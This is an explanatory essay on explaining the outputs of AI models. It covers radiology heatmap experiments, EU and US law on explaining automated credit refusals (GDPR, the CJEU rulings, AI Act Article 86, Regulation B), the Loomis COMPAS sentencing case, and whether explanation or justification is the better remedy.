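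Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Heatmaps made them 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, which is what an explanation is supposed to achieve and what the other experiments mostly failed to find. (Stefan Feuerriegel was an author of both this study and the one on GPT-4, so it would be good to see other groups repeat them.)

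The results may differ from those for the biased pneumonia model because the tasks differ. If a heatmap marks a spot on the lung, a radiologist can check that spot for a lesion without having to draw any conclusion about the network. With the biased model, clinicians had to use the heatmap to detect the network's bias as well as to diagnose the patient.

Hatherley and colleagues admit that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reply that human explanations have the same fault. They suggest making doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, or wait 30 seconds to see it. These measures may well help, but they could help just as much when the AI gives no explanation. The comparison with human explanations is also of little use to a hospital deciding whether adding a heatmap is worth its doctors' time. The hospital needs to know whether doctors make fewer mistakes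 with the heatmap.

Developers are probably better placed to use these methods than doctors. A developer who reviews several hundred heatmaps before a model goes into use may notice that they keep highlighting the bones, and has time to find out why. This is a valuable way to find faults, but a model in which none are found may still have some. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite 2022 work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanations could fail to reveal that a model was relying on a misleading pattern.

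A counterfactual explanation is the most useful kind of post hoc explanation for the refused loan applicant, because she can check it and may find something in it to dispute.

### Tasks with no readable model

A doctor who wants a summary of a patient's notes can't choose a readable model, because no list of rules or set of curves can produce the summary. The same is true of translation and most other work with ordinary language. For these tasks, the choice is between a person and a network that nobody can fully explain.

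Sometimes people can use a language model for only part of a decision. A lender, for example, could have one read an applicant's bank statements and fill in her income and savings, then put those numbers into a readable formula that makes the decision. The applicant can compare the numbers with her own statements, and anyone can check the formula. This works only if a few facts are enough to decide the case.

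An explanation of how the network chose the summary's words would be of little use to the doctor, even if it were faithful. A reference from each statement to the line in the notes that supports it would help her more. It is a justification, and she can check it without knowing anything about the network, much as the radiologist can look at the spot on the lung. But she can't use it to find a drug allergy that the summary left out. To learn how often that happens, the hospital would need people to compare a sample of summaries with the full notes, and to repeat this whenever the model changes.

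## What the law requires when an output cannot be explained

In both the European Union and the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant must often give her some explanation of the decision, even if it used a network that its own engineers can't interpret. Most of the rules call for a causal explanation, but they differ on who must give it and how much it must contain.

### The dispute over European data protection law

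The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If a lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the applicant can contest the decision, give her point of view and ask for a human to intervene. Under Articles 13 and 14, organisations that obtain her data must tell her about such decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets her request the same information later.

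None of these articles mentions an explanation of a particular decision. Recital 71 does, but recitals are part of the preamble and aren't binding by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that people had only a right to be informed. Under Articles 13 and 14, a lender must inform people before it decides anything, so it can only describe its system in general terms. Article 15 uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if a person can use it to exercise her rights. A general description of the loan network would hardly help the applicant with modest savings contest her refusal.

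The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owes the information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights, and said its customers made the actual decisions. The German court saw that on this view nobody would have to explain anything, since the agency had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

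The CJEU held that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). So the agency must explain the score, and a lender can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee pass on the agency's answer. The law firm A&O Shearman writes in *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* that the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody makes a request.

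*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information suggesting that her credit was very good, although according to the assessment the phone company used, she couldn't afford the €10.

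The CJEU decided that a person has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a step-by-step trace doesn't satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't refuse to explain on the grounds that its calculations are too complex. It must give a causal explanation, but it doesn't have to justify the result. The words "actually applied" should rule out a rationalisation, however sensible it sounds. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is a counterfactual explanation.

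CK may still find it hard to check what she receives. The Austrian court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's requirements. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases.

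The GDPR could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, among other things, to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, reports that the GDPR proposals were still under negotiation after separate changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

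### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Article 86 covers people who suffer a significant adverse decision made "on the basis of the output" of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. They can ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A lender would owe an explanation even if a loan officer had the final say. Explaining the system's role requires a causal explanation, but the "main elements of the decision" might also include the officer's reasons, so the lender might have to give some justification too.

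The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR takes precedence when a refusal is fully automated. From 20 November 2026, a new directive on consumer credit should also entitle people to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment.

The law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the most consequential change in the July 2026 amendments was postponing the duties for high-risk systems. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

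It is unclear whether the postponement affects Article 86. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* before the amendments. But the rule for classifying a system as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which is already in the Act, and a court would have to decide.

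The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking certain provisions, but Article 86 is not among them. Member states decide what penalty, if any, a lender faces for ignoring it.

### American rules on refusing credit

The American duty to explain a credit refusal is much older, and it applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

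The official commentary on Regulation B makes clear that this is a causal explanation. The lender has to name factors that its system actually scored and can't leave out a principal one, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

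The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. The Bureau also warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to confirm the approximation is accurate. In 2023 it added that lenders can't tick the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form if it isn't the real reason.

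The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so either circular may no longer reflect its enforcement policy. Withdrawing a circular doesn't remove the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpreted.

Some states have added their own rules. Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, comes closest to the European approach. It lets people question the result of certain automated profiling, learn the reason for it and, if feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different one. But it exempts banks and much of the financial data that federal law already covers, so it would seldom help someone refused a loan. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but the rule does not require them to explain those decisions. Colorado passed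 a broader law in 2024 that included a duty to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators postponed the law in 2025 while they considered changes.

### A secret score at sentencing

American courts have required less explanation for a program that scores defendants. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges related to a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The judge mentioned his high risk scores from the program, COMPAS, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept secret how it weighted the factors.

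In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal, reasoning that he could at least check the answers about him that were entered into COMPAS. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but it must not determine the sentence, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence they choose. Reports that contain the scores must also carry warnings, including that the company behind COMPAS doesn't disclose how it calculates them.

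The judge must therefore justify the sentence to the defendant, but nobody has to explain to him what caused the score. If a high score made the judge more severe, the judge could easily comply by citing the seriousness of the crime. The warnings do little to prevent this, because a judge who knows that the formula is secret still can't tell whether it was wrong about Loomis. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

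In a GDPR dispute over a trade secret, an EU court could at least see the disputed information. The AI Act's list also includes some programs that authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, so Article 86 might cover a similar score in the EU, although the Act permits exceptions.

### One refused loan under both systems

The applicant with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.2 scored 0.2 on the loan network, below the 0.5 she needed. An American lender has to find the principal reason for rejecting her. The commentary on Regulation B accepts various methods, including comparing her points for each factor with the average among applicants who just passed. This suits a scorecard, which adds up separate points for income and savings, but the network has no separate points because both of its units combine income and savings.

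Suppose the lender adapts the method by comparing her with a typical applicant who scored exactly 0.5. The reason it gives depends on which applicant it considers typical:

| Applicant who just passed | Difference from the refused applicant | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Income 0.875, savings 0.2 | Higher income | Income |
| Income 0.8, savings 0.45 | Higher savings | Savings |
| Income 0.8, savings 0.05 | Lower savings | Savings |

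Each notice names a factor that the network used, so the lender could plausibly argue that any of them is lawful. If the notice gives "income", she won't suspect that her savings lowered her score. "Savings" is closer, but almost anyone would take it to mean that she hadn't saved enough. If she then doubled her savings to 0.4, her score would rise only to 0.4 and the lender would refuse her again, while someone with the same income and savings of 0.05 would get the loan.

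A lender with a much larger network might train a simple scorecard to imitate it and take the reasons from the scorecard. To satisfy the regulator, it would check that their outputs usually match. A scorecard that always adds points for more saving would pass such a check on the loan network, where a little more saving lowers the score for only one in 16 evenly spread applicants. The notice to this applicant would then read "insufficient savings". That is accurate in that savings of 0.45 would have got her the loan, but it misrepresents the network, which had taken points off for the savings she had. The lender could use SHAP or another attribution method instead, but these methods often identify different factors as most important.

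A European lender could send a counterfactual explanation:

> We used your income (0.8) and your savings (0.2). With the same savings, you would have got the loan if your income had been at least 0.875. With the same income, you would have got it if your savings had been at least 0.45 or at most 0.05.

The lender can find these figures by running the network on other forms. The letter is more useful than the one-word American notice because its last few words reveal the fault, and the applicant can ask a human to reconsider. But a lender would be tempted to end the letter at "0.45". The shortened letter would still be true, and the CJEU has not said which variations a company must include. Leaving out the lower figure seems hard to reconcile with explaining the principles "actually applied", but the applicant could hardly object if she didn't know it was missing. With a hundred inputs instead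 of two, the lender would have to leave out most of the possible changes, and it would be difficult to tell whether it had chosen the rest honestly or to suit itself.

### Whether explanation is the right remedy

Some philosophers think these laws should require a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of how the model reached it. A model's inputs often stand in for the facts that matter, as when a postcode predicts repayment because it is correlated with income. An applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score still doesn't know whether the bank was right to refuse her a loan. A second program could write a justification from the facts of the case, without regard to how the model reached its answer, and a bank employee could accept or reject it. If the refusal was wrong, the argument for it would probably contain a mistake that a competent employee could find.

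Such arguments could disguise discrimination. A bank might refuse members of one group for credit scores below 720 and everyone else only for scores below 660, and either threshold could look reasonable on its own. Supporters of justification reply that someone has to compare many decisions to find this pattern, and that a causal explanation of one refusal wouldn't reveal it either. They are right that audits are necessary, but a single explanation can reveal more than they think. A program asked to justify refusing the applicant with modest savings might write that her income and savings together are too low for the loan. An employee would probably agree with that, but after reading the full European letter would wonder why the applicant could have got the loan with less money in the bank. In fully automated lending, there may be no employee to read the argument.

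In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that a right to an explanation is "probably not the remedy you are looking for", because few people have the time or knowledge to use one. They put more hope in measures such as impact assessments and certification, which don't rely on individuals to complain. CK's experience supports their view. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019 in a dispute over a contract worth €10 a month, but she was still trying to get a proper answer when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025.

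Her case is also a good reason to keep the right. She discovered that the agency's account of her credit contradicted the assessment the phone company had used. An auditor who checked how often the agency's scores predicted missed payments could easily have overlooked this, because the scores might have been accurate on average while the letters about them were wrong. An applicant is also more likely than an auditor to notice that a lender has recorded someone else's debt under her name.

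A duty to explain can also help applicants who never ask for an explanation. A lender that expects to have to give specific and accurate reasons has a motive to choose a model whose reasons it can find, and for loans a readable model may be almost as accurate as an unreadable one. The motive is weaker if regulators accept any plausible list of factors. Regulators could strengthen it by taking a sample of refusal notices, changing the stated factor in each application, and running the model again to see whether the decision changes.
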